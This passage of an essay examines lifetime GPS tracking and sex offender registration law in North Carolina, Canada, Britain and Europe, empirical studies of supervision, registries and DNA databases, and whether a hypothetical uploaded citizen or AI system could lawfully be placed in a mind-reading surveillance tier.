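Justice Newby's dissent emphasised that Grady's first victim was seven years old and that Grady began the second offence while under intensive supervision. Newby thought the majority had understated these crimes and replaced the legislature's judgment with its own. The majority replied that a judge could have weighed such facts if the law had allowed an individual assessment.

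The ruling covered only people who were tracked solely as recidivists and had finished all supervision. Estimates of how many people it affected differ. Markham's *Satellite-Based Monitoring Is Unconstitutional for All Unsupervised Recidivists*, a post on a University of North Carolina law blog, says more than 200 people in this category were wearing the device at the time. The Campbell Law Observer's *Tracking the Recent Decisions in North Carolina's Satellite-Based Monitoring Jurisprudence* counts about 500 people besides Grady who were no longer subject to tracking. That figure could include some who had been ordered to wear a device but were not wearing one at the time, such as prisoners.

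### Why a more serious offender lost

In *State v. Hilton* (2021), the Supreme Court of North Carolina upheld lifetime tracking for "aggravated" offenders, whose crimes involved penetration and either force or a victim under 12. Donald Hilton had served a sentence for raping one child and abusing another. Soon after his release in 2017, he left his county without permission several times and sexually assaulted his niece.

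Newby, by then chief justice, wrote the majority opinion. He argued that these offenders pose a greater danger than the recidivists in *State v. Grady*, and that tracking deters them and helps the police solve crimes. He relied on two studies of tracked offenders in California and concluded that the state no longer had to prove in each case that the device worked. He called the physical burden "more inconvenient than intrusive", although the earlier majority had rejected almost the same words.

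He also held that an aggravated offender's privacy stays reduced for life, because the law already bars him from certain jobs and places and lists his details on a public registry. Justice Stevens's objection in *Samson* that the reasoning was circular could also apply here, since the state itself had imposed those restrictions.

Newby added that tracking is less intrusive after supervision ends because nobody regularly watches the wearer's location. That may be true, but it weakens the claim that tracking protects the public. An officer who isn't watching can't intervene when a wearer approaches a school, so most of the benefit would have to come from deterring wearers, who know their movements are recorded, or from helping police investigate crimes afterward.

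Justice Earls, dissenting, accused the majority of a "heads I win, tails you lose" approach to the civil label. The state's courts had said tracking was not punishment, which let the legislature apply it to people who had offended before the law existed. The majority now defended tracking as milder than imprisonment, as though it were a lesser punishment. The majority denied that it was calling tracking punishment and said it was only comparing ways to protect the public. But the comparison helps the state only if the state could otherwise have kept the offender in prison or under supervision, and a lifetime order continues long after it has lost that option. Earls also objected that the state had never entered the California studies into evidence, so Hilton could not challenge them.

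### The ten-year cap and its removal

Three weeks before *Hilton*, the governor had signed a law that removed much of what the judges were arguing about. According to Markham's *Revisions to North Carolina's Satellite-Based Monitoring Law*, the law limited tracking to ten years and ended automatic tracking for every category of offender. Before ordering tracking, a judge now had to consider a risk assessment and find that the offender required "the highest possible level of supervision and monitoring". After five years, offenders in the most serious categories could ask a judge, instead of the parole commission, to end the tracking. The legislature also wrote into the statute its own finding that tracking deters crime.

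The cap lasted less than two years. In May 2023 the legislature overrode the governor's veto to pass a law that was mainly about abortion but also removed the cap. Dixon's *2023 Satellite-Based Monitoring Revisions* explains that offenders in the most serious categories must now wear the device for life if a judge finds that they need the highest level of monitoring. For others who have abused children, the judge chooses a period of up to 50 years. Dixon says the change applies to orders made from 1 October 2023, but the North Carolina General Assembly's summary of the law, *Care for Women, Children, and Families Act* (2023), gives 1 December.

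The 2023 law kept the requirement of an individual finding and the right to ask a judge to end the monitoring. The UNC School of Government's *Termination of Satellite-Based Monitoring Obligations* (2025) says that a wearer can petition after five years, and again two years after each refusal. It also says that the appeals courts had not yet decided whether the new periods were constitutional. Tracking ordered before December 2021 ends after ten years, but a similar offender whose tracking was ordered in 2024 may have to wear the device for life.

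Michigan also orders lifetime tracking for some offenders. In Kardasz's case, the Michigan Supreme Court, citing *State v. Grady*, asked for arguments on whether this was an unreasonable search. In December 2025 it declined to hear that part of his appeal. His tracking order therefore stands, but the court has neither approved nor rejected lifetime tracking.

### Review and a way out in other countries

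Courts elsewhere have focused less on whether registration is punishment than on whether it covers people without good reason. In *R. v. Ndhlovu* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a law that required judges to register every sex offender, and for life if he had more than one conviction. Eugene Ndhlovu had pleaded guilty to sexually assaulting two women at the same party when he was 19. The sentencing judge thought he was unlikely to reoffend, but he had to register for life because he had two convictions.

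Canada's Charter of Rights does not let a law restrict liberty more broadly than its purpose requires. By five votes to four, the Canadian court held that automatic registration broke this rule, because registering people who pose no increased risk does not help the police prevent or investigate sexual crimes. All nine judges agreed that automatic lifetime registration for people with several convictions was unconstitutional. Parliament responded in 2023 by limiting automatic registration to some serious and repeat offenders. Most others must register unless they persuade a judge to exempt them.

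In *F and Thompson* (2010), the British Supreme Court considered a rule that anyone sentenced to 30 months or more for a sexual offence had to keep the police informed of their address and foreign travel for life, with no review. One claimant had committed his offence at age 11. The court accepted that the state could require registration, even for life, but held that denying any review violated Article 8 of the European Convention. It saw no evidence that assessing risk reliably was impossible in every case, and thought that some offenders must be able to show that they no longer pose a significant risk. Since 2012, adults have been able to ask the police for a review after 15 years and appeal to a magistrates' court if refused.

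The European Court of Human Rights had already found that France's register met this standard. In *Gardel v. France* (2009), a man convicted of raping a girl complained that he would stay on the register for up to 30 years. The Court found no violation of Article 8, in part because he could ask a prosecutor to delete his entry and then appeal to a judge. It also held that registration was not a penalty. That finding might well have ended the case in the United States, but the European Court still had to decide whether registration was proportionate.

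### The case for rules that cover everyone

Governments have a serious argument against individual review: nobody can say with confidence which offenders will commit another crime, and if a judge wrongly releases a dangerous man from monitoring, his next victim suffers for the mistake. Hilton's assault on his niece shows what can happen when supervision fails. The four Canadian dissenters argued that even sex offenders whom assessors consider low risk are more likely to commit a sexual offence than other criminals are. Parliament had tried leaving the decision to judges, who exempted many offenders, and the dissenters thought it could reasonably prefer a rule with no exemptions.

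The argument is strongest at sentencing, when a court knows least about how the offender will behave after release. It is weaker after 15 years without an offence, because the sentencing judge could not have had that evidence. This may be why even the Canadian dissenters rejected automatic lifetime registration. Hilton's case also supports a blanket rule less than it appears to, since he assaulted his niece while under supervision and any sensible assessment would have identified him as dangerous.

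A state should also tolerate less error in choosing whom to monitor when the monitoring is more burdensome. An offender who poses no danger loses fairly little by confirming his address once a year, so a government may reasonably register him along with the dangerous ones. It would need much better evidence to attach a tracking device to him for life. *State v. Grady* required the state to produce that evidence, and *Hilton* largely removed the requirement.

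### A civil measure for a citizen with no conviction

The uploaded citizen's statute resembles a lifetime registration law, but it applies to her without a conviction, and she has never had a trial. In *Smith*, the Supreme Court allowed Alaska to draw general conclusions about people already convicted, and the Connecticut registrant had been able to contest the charge that put him on the registry. The government also lacks the evidence of group risk that the Canadian dissenters relied on, because there is no record of uploads committing crimes.

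Whether reading her mind counts as punishment is harder to predict. Inspection doesn't have to confine her, and a government would say that its purpose is public safety. The Michigan judges saw the burden as retributive because it depended on a past crime. She has no past crime, so the statute might look less like punishment in her case. Her better argument is that reading every upload's mind is excessive and unlike anything in the history of civil regulation.

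If she won that argument, the statute would fail completely. The label "punishment" helped Kardasz little because a court had convicted him, but under *Mendoza-Martinez* the state could not punish her at all without a criminal trial. The Constitution also prohibits bills of attainder, which are laws that punish an identifiable person or group without a trial.

Her Fourth Amendment claim does not depend on the label. A government might try to distinguish *Grady v. North Carolina* by saying that the state attached a device to Grady's body, whereas reading a server involves no physical contact. She could answer that her running mind is as close to a body as she has, and that the Supreme Court has protected phone location records even though collecting them involves no physical contact. A court that followed *State v. Grady* would then ask the state for evidence that reading uploads' minds prevents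 crime. A legislature could respond as North Carolina's did, by declaring in the statute that the monitoring works, but *Hilton* accepted that approach only for people convicted of the most serious sexual offences.

Individual review would help her if the state had to show that she was dangerous, since she could leave the tier at her first hearing. But a legislature could use Connecticut's method and put everyone who runs on a computer in the tier, whatever their risk. A hearing could then decide only whether she was an upload, which she does not dispute. That would not be enough under *F and Thompson*, because a British court would expect the review to consider whether she in particular still needed watching.

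The AI system in the variant case could use most of the same arguments once the law recognised it as a person. It would find it harder to argue that monitoring was a punishment, because it never had any privacy for the state to take away.

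## What heavier surveillance achieved and what it cost

Courts have often upheld surveillance tiers without much evidence that they reduce crime, and when judges asked for such evidence in *State v. Grady*, North Carolina had none. In studies, closer supervision of probationers and parolees has mostly failed to reduce reoffending. The evidence on sex offender registries is mixed, while a DNA register in Denmark seems to have prevented a good deal of crime. One difficulty for all of this research is that officials who watch people more closely also catch more of what they do.

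### How searches distort crime figures

Detection bias is the error of mistaking more recorded wrongdoing for more actual wrongdoing when one group is searched more often than another. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each contain 200 offenders whom only a search would reveal. The police search half of the first group at random and find about 100 offenders. They search a twentieth of the second group, also at random, and find about 10. The first group looks ten times as criminal, although the true rates are equal.

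The police could correct the error by counting offenders per search. They made 5,000 searches in one group and 500 in the other, and found two offenders per 100 searches in both. But this works only because the searches were random. If officers had searched 500 people in the second group whom they already suspected, they might have found 50 offenders, and that group would wrongly look five times as criminal as the first.

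Officials can also use biased figures to justify the searches that produced them. If they divide next year's 5,500 searches in proportion to the offenders found in each group this year, the first group, which supplied 100 of the 110, again gets 5,000 searches and the second gets 500. If the same number of people offend, the police will again find 100 offenders in the first group and 10 in the second. Officials could repeat this every year without learning that the two groups offend at the same rate.

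The bias can also hide a deterrent effect. If fear of being searched made half the offenders in the first group stop, the police would find about 50 instead of 100, which is still five times the number in the second group. A high arrest rate among closely watched people therefore doesn't prove that the surveillance failed. The bias is smaller for crimes that victims report, since the police hear about a burglary whether or not they are watching the burglar.

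### Trials of intensive supervision

When Justice Scalia suggested in *Griffin* that closer supervision could reduce reoffending, a large test of the idea had already begun. *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) describes a randomised trial of 14 programmes in nine American states between 1986 and 1991. The trial assigned about 2,000 adults to either intensive supervision or another sanction, usually ordinary probation or parole. Most were men with long criminal records, but none had a current conviction for a violent crime. Intensive supervision meant frequent meetings with an officer, unannounced drug tests and strict enforcement of the rules.

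Within a year, police had arrested about 37 percent of the people under intensive supervision and 33 percent of the comparison group. The gap was much wider for technical violations, which are breaches of supervision rules such as missing a meeting or failing a drug test. Officers recorded at least one violation for 65 percent of the intensive group and 38 percent of the comparison group.

These averages are rough, because the comparison figures come only from the eight sites where the alternative was ordinary supervision. Results from single sites are easier to interpret. In Houston, the police arrested 44 percent of parolees under intensive supervision and 40 percent of those on ordinary parole, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 81 percent of the intensive group had a technical violation, compared with 33 percent of the others, and officials sent five times as many of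 them back to prison for such violations. At the end of the year, about 30 percent of the intensive group were in prison, compared with 18 percent of the ordinary parolees.

Petersilia and Turner recognised that detection bias could explain the arrest figures, since people under intensive supervision might have committed fewer crimes but been caught for more of them. In interviews at one Californian site, participants thought they were more likely to be caught, particularly for drug violations. But the two groups had similar rates of conviction for the arrests made during the year, so there was no sign of a large drop in crime hidden by better detection.

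The trial also tested whether technical violations are an early sign of crime. In the Californian and Texan programmes, people who broke the rules were generally not arrested for new crimes more often than people who kept them. Jailing people for violations would therefore have been a poor way to prevent new crimes.

More contact with officers did not reliably mean fewer arrests. Officers in Macon, Georgia, met participants about 16 times a month and officers in Seattle between three and four times, yet the arrest rates were 42 percent in Macon and 46 percent in Seattle. In Ventura County, California, which did better than the other sites, the police arrested 32 percent of the intensive group and 53 percent of the comparison group, which was itself under fairly close supervision. Ventura's programme was the most closely supervised in California. Supporters of surveillance could therefore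 argue that the others were too mild, since participants across the trial spent an average of less than two hours a month with their officers.

Intensive supervision cost about $7,200 per person for the year, compared with $4,700 for ordinary supervision, largely because so many participants ended up in jail or prison. It was also a heavy burden, and a quarter of eligible offenders turned it down at an Oregon site that offered it as a substitute for prison. The state's prisons were so crowded that an offender sentenced to a year could expect to get out early, whereas the supervision was certain to last the full year.

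### What happened when North Carolina jailed fewer rule-breakers

Technical violations account for almost a quarter of admissions to American state prisons, at a cost of $2.8 billion a year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Safely Cut Incarceration, States Rethink Responses to Supervision Violations* (2019). The usual defence of imprisoning people for these violations is that somebody who stops reporting to his officer, or starts using drugs again, may soon commit a crime, and that prison can prevent it.

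A change in North Carolina's law allowed a large-scale test of that defence. From December 2011, judges there could generally revoke probation and impose the original prison sentence only if the person had committed a new crime or fled supervision. For other violations, they could order up to 90 days of confinement. Rose (2021), in *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, compared people who started supervised probation before and after the change. To account for general trends in crime, he also followed people on unsupervised probation, who have no probation officer and whom the change barely affected. The main analysis covered 546,006 periods of probation.

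After the change, about 53 fewer of every 1,000 people on supervised probation went to prison for technical violations in their first year, and about 20 more were arrested for new crimes. If the change affected arrests only by keeping people out of prison, about 37 percent of the people it kept out were arrested within the year, compared with an average arrest rate of 29 percent before the change.

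Both sides can use these results. The rules did identify people who were somewhat riskier than average, and the lenient policy led to more arrests, some of them presumably for crimes with victims. But most of the people spared prison were not arrested that year. The rules were also poor at finding future offenders. Before the change, revocation for the affected violations caught only about 6 percent of the people who would otherwise have been arrested. Rose calculated that for every $100 the state spent on imprisoning rule-breakers, it saved $35 on imprisoning people for new crimes. The remaining cost would be justified only if preventing one arrest were worth about $40,000 to society.

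The errors fell more heavily on Black probationers. Among those the change kept out of prison, 31 percent of Black probationers were arrested, compared with 56 percent of the others, so before 2011 the state had been imprisoning many more Black probationers who would not have been arrested if left free. The change almost eliminated the racial gap in revocations but hardly affected the gap in arrests. If the police watched Black probationers more closely, even the 31 percent would overstate how often they offended relative to the rest.

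Rose found no racial gap in punishment among people who had broken the same rule, so the problem seems to have been the rules themselves. The rules on court fees and fines were the worst. They can punish mainly people with less money, even though they apply to everyone. People failed to pay in about half of all probation periods, and nonpayment was a poor predictor of crime, worse than violations of drug and reporting rules.

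Probationers also behaved much the same after the threat of prison weakened. Rose notes that several later randomised trials found that stricter supervision rarely changes what probationers do. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that more surveillance always deters more crime. But people break some of these rules because they are poor or addicted, and a threat may do little about either.

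### Registries the police keep and registries the public can read

Sex offender registration laws give the police information about where offenders live, and notification laws make that information public. Most research has treated these as one policy. Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, separated them using the dates on which states introduced each. Their data covered more than 300,000 sexual offences in 15 states.

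They also used the size of each registry to work out whose behaviour had changed. Massachusetts applied its law to people convicted since 1981, so nearly 8,000 people had to register when it took effect, whereas Michigan's registry began empty. Publishing an empty registry can't affect registered offenders' behaviour, because there are none. If sexual offences fall anyway, the likely reason is that unregistered people fear being listed.

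Prescott and Rockoff found that reported sexual offences fell as states registered more offenders with the police. The reduction was mainly in offences against neighbours, friends and acquaintances. Offences against strangers did not rise, so offenders don't seem to have moved on to other victims. This is some of the best evidence for a surveillance tier. Detection bias is less of a worry because the study counted offences reported in each area, not arrests of registered people.

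Publication, which was meant to protect people from known offenders, was also followed by fewer offences overall, but the benefit was smaller where more people were on the registry. This pattern suggests that publication deterred people who were not yet registered but made registered offenders more likely to offend again. Prescott and Rockoff think the most plausible reason is that public exposure makes an honest life harder, so a registered offender has less to lose. They are cautious about this because the data do not follow individual offenders.

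Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, combined 18 studies of 474,640 formerly imprisoned people. They found no statistically significant effect on reoffending, whether measured by arrests or convictions, for sexual or other crimes. This is strong evidence against the claim that registries greatly reduce reoffending, but it doesn't contradict the earlier study. Zgoba and Mitchell treated registration and publication as one policy, so a benefit from registration could have cancelled out harm from publication. They also looked only at people who had already offended, so they could not measure any deterrent effect on others, and they did not exclude studies with weak designs.

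A registry's effect on reoffending is also hard to detect when reoffending is rare. In an early study from Iowa, which the combined analysis left out, 3 percent of 233 registered offenders committed another sexual offence in about four years, compared with 3.5 percent of 201 people released before the registry existed, or about seven people in each group. Even if the registry had prevented a third of new offences, a study this small would probably have missed the effect.

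In New York, researchers found that first-time offenders accounted for more than 95 percent of arrests for sexual offences. Even a registry that stopped every registered person from reoffending would therefore have prevented only a small share of these crimes, unless it also deterred people who had never been convicted.

### Denmark's DNA register and Florida's electronic tags

The most favourable evidence comes from Denmark. Until May 2005, police there could add a suspect's DNA profile to the national register only for a few very serious crimes, and only if the profile was essential to an investigation. A reform that month extended the register to people charged with any offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. By October, the share of people charged who were added to the register had risen from 4 percent to almost 40 percent.

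Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, studied 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, comparing those charged shortly before the reform with those charged shortly after it. The two groups were much alike, apart from their chance of being on the register. Being on the register reduced a man's chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, from a baseline of about 15 percent, a fall of 42 percent.

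The effect lasted but weakened. After three years the reduction was 4.7 percentage points from a baseline of 37.5 percent, and only marginally significant. Some men may have delayed their next offence rather than given up crime. The comparison also became less clear, because men in the earlier group could enter the register if they were charged again.

A DNA register helps the police solve more of the crimes that registered people commit, so charge figures should understate how much it deters crime. Anker and colleagues found a way to measure this detection bias. The Danish laboratory needed weeks to process a sample from a crime scene, so a match on the register could not have led the police to anyone they charged within three weeks of the crime. Any fall in these fast charges had to come from deterrence, while slower charges reflected both deterrence and better detection. By comparing fast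 and slow charges, the researchers estimated that registration made the police 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify the offender when a registered man committed a crime. They also estimated that a 1 percent rise in the chance of being caught reduced crime by more than 2 percent.

The register seems to have improved some men's lives. Those aged 18 to 23 spent more time in education or training, and those aged 24 to 30 spent about four more months in work over the next four years. First-time offenders were more likely to marry. Public registries appear to have the opposite effects on the people listed in them.

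Doleac's earlier study of seven American states found smaller but still useful effects. Violent offenders who gave a DNA sample were 17 percent less likely to reoffend within five years of release, and serious property offenders were 6 percent less likely, according to Undark's *Do DNA Databases Make Would-Be Criminals Think Twice?*

Doleac, in *DNA Databases Deter Crime*, argues that the loss of privacy is very small compared with cameras or GPS, because a DNA profile is just a string of numbers that identifies a person. She may understate the loss, since a profile can also lead the police to a close relative. But the police learn nothing from it about how a registered man spends his day, and he has no curfew or weekly meeting to miss. The register makes him more likely to be caught if he commits a crime without creating new ways for him to break the rules. That may be why the register worked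 better than intensive supervision, although young Danes and Americans with long records also differ in other ways.

Electronic monitoring also has some good results. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Electronic Monitoring* (2010), Bales and colleagues compared more than 5,000 Florida offenders who wore a monitoring device with a much larger number supervised without one. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that monitoring reduced the risk of failure, which included breaking the rules and absconding as well as new crimes, by about 31 percent. The state did not assign the devices at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. But we would normally expect closer monitoring to increase recorded violations, which makes the reduction more convincing.

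Anker and colleagues cite three other studies in which electronic monitoring reduced reoffending. They point out that governments have used it as an alternative to prison or pretrial detention, so some of the benefit may come from keeping people out of prison. None of this evidence shows that monitoring reduces reoffending among people who would otherwise be free and unsupervised, as Torrey Grady was in North Carolina.

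### The costs to the watched and the people around them

Many of the people who wore the devices in Florida told interviewers that monitoring had strained their families and made it harder to find or keep a job. A state that wants offenders to settle into ordinary life has to weigh these harms against the reduction in failures, particularly since the Danish results suggest that work, education and staying out of trouble are linked.

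Surveillance can also drive people away from institutions unrelated to policing. Sarah Brayne's *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014) used two large surveys of young Americans. People who had been stopped by the police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely than similar people to deal with hospitals, banks, schools and formal employers, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to volunteer or take part in religious groups, which usually keep few records. This suggests that they were avoiding record-keeping institutions rather than withdrawing from society in general.

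Employers and banks often turn away people with criminal records, which may also explain part of the pattern. Avoidance better explains the missed medical care. It harms people who go without treatment, and it can also make it harder for the police to find someone who works for cash and has no bank account.

Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang's *Fear and the Safety Net* shows that surveillance of immigrants affects citizens too. It examines Secure Communities, a federal programme that checked the fingerprints of people booked into local jails against immigration records. The government introduced it county by county from 2008, so Alsan and Yang could compare counties that had it with counties that did not yet have it. Hispanic citizens, who can't be deported, became less likely to use food stamps and to sign up for subsidised health insurance, probably because they feared that applying would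 expose a relative or friend. Officials who count only deportations will miss this effect.

### Which findings would apply to digital minds

Deterrence depends on who is being watched. The Danish men committed fewer crimes because they understood that the police were more likely to catch them and they had something to lose. The uploaded citizen has the same fears and hopes she had as a biological human, so surveillance could probably deter her too. But the Danish men had all been charged with a crime, and about 15 percent of the earlier group had a new conviction within a year. She has no record, and surveillance can't prevent many crimes among people who would rarely commit any.

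An AI system might not fear prison or care about its reputation, or it might calculate the risk of being caught far more precisely than a young man does. We can't learn which is true from studies of humans. The findings on jobs and marriage depend even more on human circumstances, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for a mind that doesn't need a wage or a home.

The uploaded citizen could not avoid surveillance by staying away from a clinic or a bank, because the state would be reading her mind directly. She could keep something off the record only by not thinking about it. Other people could still avoid her, and biological humans with no connection to the tier might stop confiding in her because officials could read whatever they told her from her memory. They would be in much the same position as the Hispanic citizens who gave up benefits to protect someone else.

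Detection bias would affect digital minds in the same way, because it depends only on how much of each group is searched. In the earlier example, suppose the first group consists of uploads and the state reads all their minds, while it still searches only a twentieth of the humans. It would find all 200 offenders among the uploads and about 10 among the humans, so uploads would look twenty times as criminal even though both groups offended at the same rate.

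The Danish method of separating deterrence from detection might not work here either, because it relied on the weeks a laboratory took to process a sample, and software that read minds continuously could report an offence at once. To compare offending by uploads and humans fairly, a government could instead count offences reported by victims, or search random samples of both groups in the same way and at the same rate. Humans would probably object to random searches of their minds, even if a machine could do them.

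## Whether running on silicon can justify a separate class

None of the four human surveillance tiers depends on what a person is made of. People enter them through a conviction, an application for aid or a lack of citizenship, and most can eventually leave. A mind would enter a tier for silicon minds just by running on silicon, and could not leave while it did.

| Class | Way in | Way out | Duration | Individual finding | Stated ground |
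|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parolees | Conviction, then early release | End of the parole term | Rest of the sentence | Conviction; in California, nothing on the need for searches | Parole is part of the punishment, and many parolees reoffend |
| Welfare recipients | Applying for aid | Giving up the aid | As long as the aid lasts | Usually none | The public may check where its money goes |
| Immigrants | Living in a country without its citizenship | Naturalising or leaving | Until then, which can mean for life | Often none | The government controls who may enter and stay |
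| Registered offenders | Conviction | End of a fixed term, or a successful review where the law allows one | Years or life | Conviction; current risk only in some places | Regulation protects the public |
| Minds on silicon (proposed) | Uploading, or starting to exist as software | None in practice | As long as the mind exists | None | Outsiders cannot see harms inside computers |

Registered offenders may have no way to leave their class, but a court convicted them before they were put in it. Welfare applicants may be inspected without any finding about them, but they can stop claiming. Members of a class defined by running on silicon usually cannot leave it, and they have done nothing that could justify putting them in it. An AI system did nothing before it entered the class, and although an uploaded citizen chose to upload, that is neither an offence nor a claim on anyone's money.

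### Status and conduct

In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics. A Los Angeles police officer had seen needle marks on Lawrence Robinson's arms. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him of being an addict even if it did not agree that he had used drugs in the city. The Supreme Court held that imprisoning someone for a status was cruel and unusual punishment. It compared addiction to an illness and wrote that even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold. California could still punish people for buying, using or selling drugs.

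A law that made it a crime to run on a computer would probably fail for the same reason. But the statute that applies to the uploaded citizen does not make her existence a crime, and *Robinson* limits only what a state may punish. The Court accepted in that case that a state could confine addicts for compulsory treatment. A government that described its mind-reading as protective could cite that part of the opinion.

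A government could also regulate conduct that nobody in the class can avoid. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed an Oregon city to fine and jail people for camping on public land, although homeless residents argued that they had nowhere else to sleep. The majority reasoned that the city was punishing an act, and that the ban covered backpackers as well as homeless people. A legislature could make it an offence to run on an uninspected machine. An upload has to run on some machine, so she could obey only by accepting inspection.

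### When courts review a classification strictly

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". Every law treats some people differently from others, so courts allow most distinctions that have a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Under this test, the state needs no evidence, and the class need only roughly match the problem. Courts apply strict review to a few classifications, above all race and national origin, and require a compelling reason for them. Foreigners get strict review against the states under *Graham*, but not against Congress under *Mathews*.

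To decide whether a class needs strict review, the Supreme Court has asked whether its members have suffered a history of discrimination, share an obvious or unchangeable trait, and lack political power. It has also considered whether the trait affects what people can contribute to society. Poverty did not qualify in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), a challenge to Texas's use of local property taxes to help fund schools. The majority thought residents of poorer districts were too large and varied a group to need special protection. Lower courts have also refused strict review for people with criminal records, because a record results from a person's own conduct. Welfare recipients and registered offenders have therefore had to rely mainly on other arguments, such as privacy or the limits on punishment.

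Uploads would meet some of the criteria, since the uploaded citizen cannot change her substrate and the first uploads would be a tiny minority. They would have no history of discrimination, but it would be odd to require one before protecting them. The harder question would be whether substrate affects what a person can do. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to recognise new protected classes since the 1970s, so courts would probably apply the lenient test.

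An uploaded citizen could still win a challenge to the surveillance statute under the lenient test. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for nursing homes or fraternity houses. The Supreme Court refused to apply stricter review, partly because intellectual disability does affect what people can do. It ruled against the city anyway, because the city's reasons applied equally to buildings that needed no permit, and it concluded that the requirement rested on prejudice. The uploaded citizen could ask why the state reads her mind but ignores a biological person who rents a thousand servers. A court that wanted to uphold the statute could answer that software is easy to copy, and that might be enough under the lenient test.

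Courts also apply strict review when a law burdens a fundamental right, whatever class it affects. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which concerned obscene films in a man's home, the Supreme Court condemned giving government "the power to control men's minds". If the uploaded citizen knows that officials can read her every thought, she may try not to have some of them, so reading her mind could control it indirectly. This argument might serve her better than asking a court to recognise a new protected class.

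### Surveillance by race

Governments have also watched people because of a trait they were born with and could not change. In 1713 New York City prohibited enslaved Black and Indigenous people over 14 from being in the streets after dark without a lantern or a lit candle. Anyone who broke this rule could be whipped. Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015), a study of the surveillance of Black people, treats the lantern as a surveillance technology because it made the person carrying it visible to everyone.

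In the slaveholding South, an enslaved person away from his owner's land generally had to carry a written pass, which patrols could demand to see. If his owner freed him, officials still watched him because of his race. From 1793 Virginia required free Black people to register with a local clerk and renew the registration regularly. The clerk recorded details such as their age, colour and height.

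South Africa's pass laws covered most of the country's population. Under a 1952 act, Black men aged 16 or over, and in later years Black women, had to carry a reference book that recorded where they could live and work. Failing to produce it was a crime. White South Africans faced no comparable check. Police arrested millions of people under the pass laws before the government repealed them in 1986.

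Strict review has not always stopped surveillance or confinement based on ancestry. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that racial restrictions required "the most rigid scrutiny" but upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast. The Court did not disown that decision until 2018.

The statute covering the uploaded citizen has much the same form as these laws. It applies to her because of what she is, and nothing she does can end it. Like a free Black Virginian, she is neither owned nor serving a sentence, but officials still watch her.

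Critics of the comparison could point out that racial laws relied on false claims about Black people, whereas software really can be copied and can run faster on better hardware. People may choose to upload, while nobody chooses a race, although an AI system does not choose its substrate either. Some will object to any comparison between software and enslaved people, whose capacity to suffer was never honestly in doubt. That is a good objection to treating current AI systems as though their consciousness were established, but it is weaker for an upload who has a human's memories and abilities, unless there is good reason to think she is not conscious.

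The purposes of the laws may differ too. Slave passes and reference books helped those who used workers' labour to control them, while a defender of a separate tier for silicon minds would cite public safety. But Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant digital mind could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass". Tracking every copy could help employers control these minds as well as help officials protect them.

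### The principle of substrate non-discrimination

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed a principle of substrate non-discrimination in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). It holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. They argued that denying this would be similar to racism, because silicon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. They proposed a matching principle for beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

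The conditions limit the principle considerably. It leaves open whether a computer can be conscious, and it allows substrate to matter where a difference in substrate changes what a being can do or feel. The uploaded citizen has her old abilities, so she meets the functionality condition, but whether she has the same conscious experience is still disputed. The AI system in the variant case has the same abilities, but there is less reason to assume that its experience resembles hers. If it does, the second principle would give it the same status, even though engineers built it.

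Bostrom and Shulman discuss two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren held that a being's relationships can raise its moral status, as with babies and pets. Shelly Kagan thinks status can also depend on what a being might easily have been, which would give a severely disabled human higher status than an animal with similar faculties. Neither exception does much to justify surveillance of an uploaded citizen, who may still have a family and used to be a biological human.

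Equal moral status does not always require equal treatment, so Bostrom and Shulman can accept the principle and still favour special limits on copying. They also think people may have to limit how they apply the principle to make it politically workable. The principle alone therefore cannot rule out the tier, but it does require the government to justify the tier by something other than the fact that digital minds run on silicon.

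### Harms hidden inside computers

Bostrom and Shulman's reasons for monitoring hardware suggest an argument for inspecting digital minds:

1. Some grave harms can happen entirely inside a computer.
2. People outside the computer cannot see them.
3. A state may inspect places where grave harms would otherwise stay hidden.
4. Therefore, a state may inspect the minds that computers host.

The first premise is reasonable if digital minds are possible, and Bostrom and Shulman think such minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. They support the second premise by noting that wider use of cryptography could make some activities easier to hide.

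The third premise is more doubtful, because people also commit grave violence inside homes, and states do not inspect every home to find it. The Court in *Wyman* cited the child's needs, but it approved visits only to families receiving aid. A defender could reply that an abused child may meet a teacher, doctor or neighbour, while a mind confined to a private server may never meet anyone. This difference could justify inspecting servers more readily than homes.

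Even then, the conclusion does not follow, because the argument supports inspecting people who run computations, whether they are biological or digital. It gives no general reason to inspect the minds being run. Suppose a biological person rents servers and uses them to create and torment conscious minds. He commits the kind of harm the argument describes, but the tier would include his victims and not him, because his mind runs on a brain. To stop him, an inspector would need to find out who ordered the computation and what it was doing. If the uploaded citizen rented extra servers, the state would have the same reason to inspect those.

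Mind crime is harder to deal with in this way. If an AI created conscious beings inside its own thoughts and abused them, the offender and the victims would be in the same running mind, so an inspector might have to read it. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation. A host could therefore check whether a mind was using more computing power than it needed to run itself. This check could miss the abuse of simpler conscious beings, which might need little computing power, but it would show which minds could be running another of human complexity. The uploaded citizen's computing use would be ordinary, so it would give the state no reason to look further.

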